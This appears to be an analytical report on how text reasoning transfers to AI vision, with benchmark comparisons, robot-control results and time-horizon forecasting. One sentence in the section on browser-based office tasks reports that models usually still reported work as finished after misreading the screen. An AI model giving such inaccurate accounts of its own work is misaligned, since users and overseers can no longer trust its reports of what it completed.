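When language helps vision, it does so mainly through reasoning. Han and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text, then gave each the same vision encoder and visual training. Models trained on more reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, did better on visual tests, until such text made up about 75% of the total. Text describing how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

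The differences were modest, with average visual scores ranging from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures in that search. When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other encoders, scores on the visual tests that need the most reasoning rose in almost the same way with all three. Scores on tests of perception followed no common pattern and depended more on the encoder and on the examples in the final stage of training. Across 105 of the models, scores on the two kinds of test were almost unrelated, which is further evidence that "vision" is more than one ability.

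Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Open Vision Reasoner*, tried to transfer reasoning into a model that could already process images. They trained the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, on about 2 million worked solutions without images. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage included problems with images. The model's score on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, rose from 25.5% to 51.8%.

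That doubling followed both stages, so it doesn't cleanly measure transfer from text. But Wei and colleagues report that scores on reasoning problems with images climbed steeply during the text-only stage, so a good part of the gain probably came from text. They also noticed that the written solutions contained phrases such as "let me visualize", and that the model soon applied this habit from text to pictures, going back to the image to check its work.

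*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) describes a more isolated test that involved no retraining. The researchers ran a language model twice on each question and its answer, once with the reasoning written out in between and once without. They subtracted the model's internal activity in the second run from its activity in the first, then averaged the differences over many questions to get a "reasoning vector". They then added this vector to the internal activity of a vision-language model built from the same language model.

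Vectors made entirely from text questions raised scores on three benchmarks with images by 0.3 to 2.3 points in both models tested. These gains are tiny. The largest amounts to seven more correct answers if the researchers used the 304-question version of MathVision, as the scores suggest. Vectors from the original language model worked better than vectors from the vision-language model itself. Visual training seems to have made the model's text reasoning slightly harder to use, which fits the small losses in Meta's experiments.

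### Where the transfer stops

The same studies show that text training does not teach a model to see. A reasoning vector changes how a model works with the information it has extracted from an image, so it can't directly correct a misread number or a missed object. Wei and colleagues tested perception after each stage of their training:

| Test | Original model | After text-only training | After reinforcement learning |
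|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.3 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| POPE (whether an object is in the image) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| BLINK (basic visual judgments) | 53.7 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| MMBench, English (broad visual skills) | 85.3 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 49.0 | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Six of the nine reported perception scores fell after the text-only stage, and five were still below their starting point after reinforcement learning. A model can therefore get much better at solving problems about diagrams while getting somewhat worse at identifying what is in a photograph.

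Recalling facts about what an image shows may be another limit on transfer, though the evidence is thinner. The largest model that Wu and colleagues trained with images correctly answered 58% of the questions in TriviaQA, a text-only quiz, but only 14% in SimpleVQA, which asks for facts about things in pictures. From the smallest of the six model sizes to the largest, the TriviaQA score more than tripled, while the SimpleVQA score roughly doubled. To answer a SimpleVQA question, a model has to recognise the subject and then recall the fact it has stored under the subject's name, and either step can fail. The two tests ask different questions, so part of the gap may exist only because SimpleVQA is harder.

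### Whether text and images lead to the same representations

Training on text might help a model with images because both describe the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues built on this idea in 2024 with the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models grow and learn from more varied data, their representations (the patterns of numbers they produce internally for each input) converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, whether they learn from text or images. The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there see of real things.

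Han and colleagues describe the usual way to measure how similarly a vision model and a language model represent the same things. Researchers take a set of images with captions. For each image, they find the 20 other images that the vision model represents most similarly. For the image's caption, they find the 20 other captions that the language model represents most similarly. They then count how many images on the first list have their captions on the second. With 1,000 pairs, the lists from two unrelated models would overlap by about 2% by chance, so a higher figure indicates some similarity in which things the models represent as alike.

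Other evidence is less direct. Han and colleagues point out that language models trained without images can write programs that draw recognisable scenes. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) started an image classifier from the weights of a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B. It reached 64.7% on a 100-category benchmark, compared with 49.3% for the same network started from random weights. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that matter most when a mathematical language model and a vision-language model reason, and found that the two models shared 74.5% of them.

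Each of these results has another possible explanation. The two models that Cui and colleagues compared have a common ancestor, so they may have inherited the shared neurons rather than developed them independently. Turning those neurons off cut scores on a visual mathematics test to zero, which is lower than guessing would give on its multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the models had stopped producing usable answers, rather than losing only their ability to reason.

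Luo and Shen's classifiers pose a similar problem. Luo and Shen also gave images random labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn. A small network that started from language weights still memorised 94% of the labels, compared with 34% for one that started from random weights. Language training evidently makes a network easier to train on anything, and that alone might account for much of the improvement on real images.

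The similarity measure can overstate convergence. Captions are written to describe their images, so the two agree more closely than most text and most of the visible world do. Han and colleagues also average over three vision models. One of them, CLIP, learned from captions, and another learned from images that people had sorted into named categories. The third is the fairest test because it alone learned without words.

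In the experiment with simple objects, a single network learned what "yellow" means in a question but couldn't use that knowledge to draw. If this can happen within one network, two networks that converge on similar representations won't necessarily make an ability in one modality available in the other.

A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which text and image models represent roughly the same things as similar, fits all of these results. It would also help explain why transfer is so one-sided. If a language model can learn much of the structure of the visible world from text, it has less left to learn from images, except about things people rarely write down, such as the layout of a maze. Convergence would then make vision a worse early sign of general capability, because language models would acquire the shared structure first.

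### What the direction of transfer means for forecasts

An advance in text reasoning is a reasonable sign that visual reasoning will improve too, particularly in vision-language models built on the improved language model. Gains are likely on diagrams, charts and science questions with pictures, but counting objects and reading small print will probably not improve much.

In the other direction, from vision to language, the update should be small. Suppose a lab announces a much better score on visual understanding and says it trained on far more images. In these experiments, more visual training left average text scores about the same or slightly lower, so transfer alone gives almost no reason to expect the model to be better at mathematics or coding too (a likelihood ratio close to 1). An impressive image generator is even weaker evidence, since training on generation had little effect even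 on visual understanding. Verbal problems about space are the exception, though the evidence for this is still limited. These conclusions apply only to transfer between modalities within one model. A larger update could be justified if the score rose because of a new training method or cheaper compute.

These conclusions come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and there are good reasons to think the results could change with size. If text and images compete because a network has limited capacity, they should compete less in a larger one. The Meta researchers expect that the point at which competition outweighs mutual benefit may shift in models with over a trillion parameters. They also suggest, though nobody has shown it yet, that a model of that size might use image generation as an internal simulator for physical reasoning, which would turn the neutral result into a positive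 one.

Small models also limit what researchers can measure. Meta's text tests covered common sense, simple science and trivia, because models of this size can do little else. These experiments therefore could not show whether visual training helps with research mathematics or with software projects that take a day.

The largest gap is reinforcement learning, which leading models now go through after pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, while reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it can teach general habits such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake. Wei and colleagues found that habits like these carried over from text to images, and in principle they could also carry over from images to text. This may not happen with every visual task, however. When Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning on counting and on reading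 text in images, the model's scores improved but its answers did not get longer, so it was probably not learning more elaborate reasoning that it could use elsewhere. Visual puzzles that take many steps might give a different result.

A lab could test whether training on visual reasoning improves other abilities by giving two copies of a strong model equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one on visual puzzles and the other on written puzzles. It would then test both on mathematics and coding without images. If the copy trained on visual puzzles improved nearly as much as the other, progress on visual reasoning would predict general capability much better than the pretraining experiments suggest.

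## How well the strongest general models see

Tests of finished models can show whether strong reasoning and strong vision occur together, though they cannot isolate causes as training experiments do. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract tasks such as chess or algebra are easier to program than the seeing and moving that small children do without effort. To explain this, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1980s that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had barely begun on abstract thought, so people badly underestimate how complicated seeing and moving are.

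Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly AI survey, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. On a test of reading analog clocks, the best model, GPT-5.4, got 50.6% right, compared with about 90% for people.

### Children's puzzles and tangled ropes

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) contains 388 picture questions that require almost no language or knowledge. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the test-taker has to say which item goes in which bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the newspaper correctly but switched lines at a crossing and swapped the other two.

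Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the full set of questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Children took a 20-question version. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives scores read from the published chart: about 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds, 88% for twelve-year-olds and 45% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each question is worth five percentage points, so Gemini's lead over the three-year-olds was about one question.

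Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds find such tasks effortless, but the three-year-olds they tested got more than half of them wrong. All the children came from one school. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison that month with different puzzles. Its six- and seven-year-olds averaged 95% and GPT-5 averaged 67%. It tested only three children, but children of about the same age scored 65% in Chen and colleagues' study, which shows how much "the level of a six-year-old" depends on the choice of puzzles. The comparison with adults is more reliable, and the models scored far below them.

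Chen and colleagues suspect that models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and then reason about that. This works for "a red cube behind a green cylinder" but not for a winding line, which has no short description.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested this idea with ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions designed so that no brief description of the image contains the answer. One task is to follow a tangled rope from one marked end to the other and list the labelled points in order. Three people averaged 96.1% overall, taking about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which led most reasoning and coding rankings at the time, solved 3.5%. All six models tested got every rope question wrong, while the people got them all right.

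The gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is only six questions, which could be luck. More importantly, both scored close to the two questions that GPT-5.5 got right without seeing the images. The marking was strict, since one wrong label in a long list made the whole answer wrong, but models rarely came near a complete list. In three path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. More reasoning did not help much. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold.

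Models improved much more when Zhang and colleagues let them write and run code to crop, measure and trace parts of the image. Fable 5 went from 3 correct answers to 43, and GPT-5.5 from 9 to 32. Coding skill could therefore make up for a good part of the missing vision, and it put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5. But this approach took Fable 5 about 14 minutes per question, and it failed when the model couldn't see that the program had gone wrong. In one maze, a program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a path straight through it, and the model accepted the drawing after looking at it.

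### Thirty-four visual abilities

These results describe models from before September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That month, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared Astra with five other general models on 34 visual capabilities, using questions from 55 benchmarks. BabyVision was one of the 55, although the results table combines its questions with others. Astra came first in 32 of the 34 capabilities. Some of the scores were:

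| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Specialist or earlier model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | – | 98.0 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 79.3 | – | 95.8 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 92.5 | 78.8 | – | 78.7 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6 | – | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Object detection | 89.1 | 31.1 | 78.4 | – |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 57.9 | 91.0 | – |
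| Locating body joints | 75.2 | 19.6 | 83.6 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 22.1 | 57.1 | 82.0 |
| Finding things in satellite images | 26.4 | 16.8 | 75.5 | – |

Each benchmark has its own human baseline, measured with different people under different conditions, so Astra's 0.2-point lead over people in 2D spatial reasoning is a tie. Its deficits of 22 points in visual recognition and 58 in microscopy are too large to dismiss in the same way.

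Rasheed and colleagues propose that general models do well when the answer depends on what a picture means, and badly when it depends on exact measurement, faithful reproduction or fine distinctions that only experts know. When Astra used an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result looked convincing but had five pins where the original had four. In three-dimensional reconstruction, its error was 2.3 times that of a specialist model. Moravec's paradox does not describe this table as well. Young children learn both reading and counting, yet Astra equals people at reading and trails them at counting. It does worst at reading microscope slides, which takes people years of training.

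The same division appears in medicine. On questions that combine medical images with medical knowledge, Astra scored 86.0 and people scored 45.5. On microscope images of tissue, models could often find the cell nuclei but lacked a pathologist's ability to tell the types apart reliably, even though they knew in words what diseases look like.

More reasoning closed some of these gaps. With it, Astra matched humans at 2D spatial reasoning and a specialist model at 3D object detection, though the highest reasoning settings could cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest. These results agree with the training experiments, in which reasoning carried over from text to images.

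### Questions that people find easy

In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) released *HumanSightBench*, a test of 2,876 questions that ordinary people can be expected to get right. They kept a question only if three people, working separately, all answered it correctly and models could not answer it from the text alone. Astra scored highest, at 65.6%, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 63.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, scored 37.2%.

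Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers every score, and counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was correct, which raises every score. The scores are therefore better for comparing models or types of question than for measuring how much of everyday vision AI has mastered.

Counting was the weakest skill. Astra did best, solving 27.5% of those questions. One picture contained 106 rings of the same colour, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. Astra scored 82.7 for counting in the study by Rasheed and colleagues, so how well it counts depends largely on the pictures.

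Line tracing, by contrast, improved quickly. Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions and Qwen 3.8 Max solved 80%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28%. These questions resemble the tangled bins of BabyVision and the ropes of ActiveVision, so the January and July scores probably understate what the best models can do now. However, the line-tracing questions may be easier than ActiveVision's ropes, and three attempts make a correct answer more likely.

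Models' difficulty with counting may come partly from how they receive images rather than from a general lack of visual ability. In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team examined a model from the Qwen 3.8 series, which converts each 32-by-32-pixel square of an image into one token. They placed between 6 and 20 clear shapes in a strip ten tokens long. With fewer shapes than tokens, the model counted correctly at least 93% of the time. With ten shapes, its accuracy fell to 27%, and with more than ten it was zero.

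A simple classifier trained on the same ten tokens identified the correct number every time, so the tokens still contained the information. The language model seems to have counted by moving along the strip about one token per object, which fails when several objects share a token. Enlarging a picture spreads its details over more tokens, and in one photograph this corrected the model's count of the stripes on a shoe from three to four. But choosing a better size for each image raised average scores on 29 benchmarks by only 0.7 to 2.7 points in the four models tested, so most errors must have other causes.

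### Similar overall scores, very different vision

Two strong general models can differ widely at object detection, the task of drawing a box around every object of the requested kinds. A box counts only if it overlaps sufficiently with the correct one. Astra scored 89.1, a specialist detector 78.4, and Fable 5 31.1. Yet OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the two general models almost the same score on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with Fable 5 slightly ahead.

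Other visual tests give similar contrasts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes results for Chartography, a benchmark of the specialised charts that doctors, engineers and traders use. Putting these scores together gives:

| Model | General index | Object detection | Specialised charts | HumanSightBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 89.1 | 71% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | – | 45% | 37.2% |
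| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 31.1 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | – | 46.2% | – |

Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Astra on the general index but 25 points lower on reading charts. If a single ability determined performance everywhere, models with such similar general scores would have roughly equal vision. The gap fits a small pattern that Epoch AI found in older models, in which Claude models were worse at vision than their overall level suggested.

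Fable 5 can see reasonably well despite its low detection score, which probably reflects the particular difficulty of boxing every item in a crowded scene. It found a single object from a description almost as well as Astra (87.0 against 93.1) and read text in images equally well. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) gives scores for answering questions about pictures in areas such as counting, depth and comparison. In the eight areas with available scores, Fable 5 was at most about 11 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some it was slightly ahead of several other leading models. Even so, Astra was ahead of Fable 5 in all 30 capabilities for which Rasheed and colleagues scored both, by 0.6 to 58 points.

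The general index also doesn't capture some of what changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions, OpenAI reports 7.8% for Sol and 99.9% for Astra. Some of that increase came from settings that let Astra keep its earlier reasoning from move to move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the same simple set-up that ARC Prize offers every developer's model, which is still a very large advance. Astra's vision therefore improved at about the same time as its ability to learn new games, even though its score on the general index barely changed.

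Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these scores whether one improvement caused the other. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, any of which could have improved both abilities. Better vision could have made the games easier to play, better reasoning could have helped with the visual tests, or the company could have paid for more training data of both kinds. Comparing Astra with Fable 5 is even less informative, because the two differ in developer, data and probably size.

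Fable 5 shows that a model can be among the best at reasoning and coding with only moderate vision. Vision could still matter to reasoning, because the model might have reasoned better, worse or the same with more visual training.

### From seeing to acting

Robots are a harder test of Moravec's paradox because they have to move as well as see. Until recently, developers trained a separate model for each type of robot or task. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers instead connected Astra to robots without changing its weights and tested it on 12 benchmarks, nearly all in simulation. Astra first studied recorded demonstrations, if the benchmark had them, and prepared notes, example movements and small programs for itself. It then controlled the robot by looking at camera images, choosing an action and checking the result.

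Under the usual step limit, Astra equalled or beat the best published result on most of the benchmarks. On RoboDojo, which requires precise work with two arms, it scored 81.9% when given ten times as many steps, roughly three times its score under the usual limit. Most of that gain came from noticing failed actions and trying again. The demonstrations raised success on four tasks for a simulated humanoid from 70.8% to 90.8%. They helped less when the test differed from what they had shown.

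The team also tried Astra on eight real robot set-ups. It was good at picking things up from a table and even moved a camera to get a better view, but it had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Repeated attempts had helped a lot in simulation but were often impossible on real robots, which can break things and wear out. Astra also struggled to tell whether a task had succeeded, and in a simulated home it could leave a refrigerator open while working on the next step. The same weakness limited the models that wrote code for ActiveVision, because a model can't correct an error it doesn't see, whether it is using a program or a robot arm.

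Homes are also less predictable than simulations. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in one simulated benchmark but 12% of real household tasks. Astra's success on real robots still varied greatly from task to task, so the gap between simulations and real homes has probably not closed.

In the Astra results, a model that OpenAI advertised mainly for office work, coding and science could control many kinds of robot after reading demonstrations. This suggests that progress in general models can spread to physical tasks without a separate breakthrough in each. It is less clear how much of this came from reasoning and how much from vision. The team got better results when Astra specified where the robot's hand should go than when it set the angle of each joint. Having Astra check and correct movements proposed by a small specialist controller also worked better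 than using Astra alone, though it was expensive. Astra seems to have contributed mostly planning and correction, with the specialist better suited to fine movements.

### Whether general intelligence requires vision

According to Moravec's paradox, perception is hard to build. A stronger claim is that a system cannot become generally intelligent unless it learns from perception. Yann LeCun, who pioneered the convolutional networks that AlexNet later used, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, long before they can speak. They build a "world model", which they use to predict what is likely, what is possible and what will follow from an action. Teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know from this model what happens when a car leaves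 the road. Much of this common sense never appears in writing, so LeCun concludes that a system trained on text can acquire only a shallow version of it.

LeCun later added an argument about quantities. A large language model of 2024 trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the two optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

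16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this estimate, the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the language model. The arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from them. A child sees nearly the same thing from one second to the next, while text summarizes what other people have already noticed. The text a model learns mathematics from contains the results of centuries of work, which no child could discover by looking around.

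People born blind grow up with full general intelligence, so any claim that general intelligence depends on sight has to be broadened to include touch, hearing and movement. The broader claim is more plausible, and LeCun's theory of world models does not depend on sight. But it gives vision a smaller role, because another sense could make up for a lack of sight.

The record of AI models counts against the claim for reasoning. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek-R1, a text-only Chinese model, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025 in a ranking based on users' votes. Fable 5 led most reasoning and coding rankings but solved only 3 of 85 questions in ActiveVision. Its results show that a model can reach the top in reasoning while failing visual tasks that people solve in half a minute, though they aren't evidence about models that never see images, because Fable 5 trained on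 them. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how this can happen. It recorded the positions of objects and the rules of each game in a compact algebra of its own, then used those symbols to plan its moves. With its developer's settings, it needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of the levels.

LeCun could reply that mathematics, code and grid games have exact rules that can be written in symbols, and that the physical world does not. The remaining failures with soft objects, precise contact and unfamiliar mechanisms are the kind that the theory of world models predicts. Astra's success with robots weakens this reply but does not refute it. Astra trained on images, and OpenAI has not said how much of its training data showed the physical world, so its abilities could have come from the kind of learning that LeCun recommends. In a fair test, a model that reasons as well as Astra but has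 learned only from text would control a robot using written descriptions of the scene.

How much a model's vision matters also depends on the definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues assign visual processing 10% of the total score, so a system without sight could still score close to 90% on their scale. The same system would not count as general under a definition that requires it to cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen.

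AI models have mostly learned to reason well before learning to see well. They won gold medals in mathematics before they could reliably read a clock, and they became much better at following tangled lines only after they had become expert programmers. If general intelligence had to grow out of perception, machines would learn to see well first, as infants do, and vision would be an excellent early sign of general intelligence. But anyone who expected advanced reasoning to come only after human-level vision would have been surprised by much of the progress in reasoning in 2025 and 2026.

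## Whether trends in one domain can be extended to others

If visual abilities trail reasoning by a steady interval, a forecaster could shift the curve for mathematics later by a few years to estimate when AI will be able to do a given visual or physical task. This requires a unit of progress that is roughly comparable across fields. The most serious attempt at one is the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people.

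### Estimating a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt a set of tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and a logistic curve describes the decline:

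chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, or how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Log₂ counts doublings, so the expression in the inner brackets is the number of doublings between t and h. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 for a typical slope of 0.6.

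With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. The task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, its 80% horizon, is only about 12 minutes.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so it isn't the time a model can work unattended.

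The doubling time is how long it takes the best model's horizon to double. If that horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months.

Doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Errors that affect only long tasks would be worse because they would distort the trend itself. Such errors are a real possibility because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

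Equal ratios may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 software tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

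### Horizons by domain in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, and a different method to driving. The situation at that time was:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
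| Tesla's driving system | Calculated from distance between interventions | About 20 months |
| Understanding videos | No usable figure | – |

Many of the human times were rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 problems from the MATH benchmark and estimated the lengths of programming puzzles from memories of preparing for job interviews. Some benchmarks published only a total score, which is not enough to determine both a horizon and a slope, so Kwa assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score.

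Of these domains, computer use comes closest to testing whether vision holds models back. OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer from pictures of the screen, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after a correct plan. Poor vision or poor aim could therefore explain some of the short horizon, but vision can't have been the whole problem, because models were about equally far behind on WebArena, where they could read the text and structure of a web page directly.

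For driving, METR used reports from Tesla owners of how far the system drove before a person had to take over. Kwa converted the distances to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If interventions happen at a constant average rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so an average of one hour gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. Owners may have used the system mainly on roads they expected it to handle, which would inflate the result. Kwa thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get the necessary data. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes one company's product, and the best self-driving cars may have improved at a different rate.

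Video had the opposite problem, since models did well but question difficulty depended little on video length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this gradual decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that is not evidence that the model could do 16 hours of skilled work.

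A question about an hour-long film may depend on only two or three moments, and a person can skip to them. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the real relationship between video length and difficulty, Kwa used a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the true effect could have been zero. A long programming task differs because it usually contains more steps that can go wrong. The time people need to answer the questions might predict difficulty better than video length, but Kwa found no ready source of such times.

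### Converting a gap into years

A forecaster can turn the gap between two domains into a delay:

delay = log₂(ratio of the horizons) × doubling time of the slower domain

If computer use had a horizon one-fiftieth as long as software's, it was 5.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, it would reach software's 2025 level in about two years. At Tesla's rate of 20 months per doubling, closing the same gap would take more than nine years.

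Uncertainty about the gap between two domains' time horizons matters less than uncertainty about how fast the horizons grow. If horizons double every four months, a domain whose horizon is 40 times shorter lags by 21 months, and one whose horizon is 100 times shorter lags by 27. Misestimating a horizon by a factor of 2.3 changes the lag by about five months at that rate, but by two years if horizons double about every 20 months.

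The calculation gives the time computer use needs to reach software's old level, not to catch up with software as it improves. If both horizons double every four months, the computer-use horizon stays 50 times shorter. If one doubles every 4 months and the other every 20, the ratio between them grows more than fivefold each year.

A forecaster who knew only the software trend in 2025 could not have predicted whether computer use would take two years or nine. That depended on the rate of progress in computer use itself, so even a few measurements of computer use were more useful than a precise curve for software.

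The unequal difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found could shorten such delays. A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is 2 minutes, and the climb from 2 to 30 minutes, which was the easy part on software tasks, makes up 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings needed to reach 100 minutes. Computer use may not have a similar easy stretch, because the flat region may have come from the particular software tasks in the set.

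### Software and computer use by late 2026

Software horizons kept growing at about the 2024 rate or slightly faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after a model that managed about five. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so some of the jump could have been noise.

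In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the November figure comes from new, harder tasks, added because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

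Computer use also improved quickly. On OSWorld, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, slightly above the 72.4% that people scored in the benchmark's original study. Assuming METR's usual slope and tasks of equal length, the rise amounts to about 3.5 doublings in a year, or one every three to four months. This rough estimate suggests that computer use kept improving at the rate METR had found and did not slow to the rate of Tesla's driving system.

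On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75. These are the models' own working times, not time horizons.

The best evidence that models can now use a screen by sight is Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Much of the original OSWorld could be done through text commands, which this test did not allow. Most of the few lost points came from misreading the screen, and the models usually still reported the work as finished. With code tools instead of a browser, the best models scored about two points higher at a third to a half of the cost.

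A score of 98% can't be converted into a time horizon without human times for the tasks, and the horizon would be unreliable for models this close to the ceiling. The two-year estimate for computer use has therefore held up in a general sense, which doesn't require knowing the exact month the horizon passed software's 2025 level. The estimate came from extending computer use's own trend, so its success is little evidence about driving, where the same calculation gave nine years.

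### Why some trends accelerated together

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: Epoch AI's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure, then compared how well the curves predicted later results. The main comparison used predictions six months ahead.

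Three measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other rising curves fitted almost as well, so the study is good evidence of an acceleration but not of its exact shape.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers had probably not emphasised in training. But the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could have gone unnoticed.

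The three accelerating measures also overlap. The capabilities index includes mathematics and coding benchmarks, so it isn't independent evidence of faster progress in those fields. None of the four measures is mainly visual, so the study doesn't test whether vision accelerated in 2024 as mathematics did.

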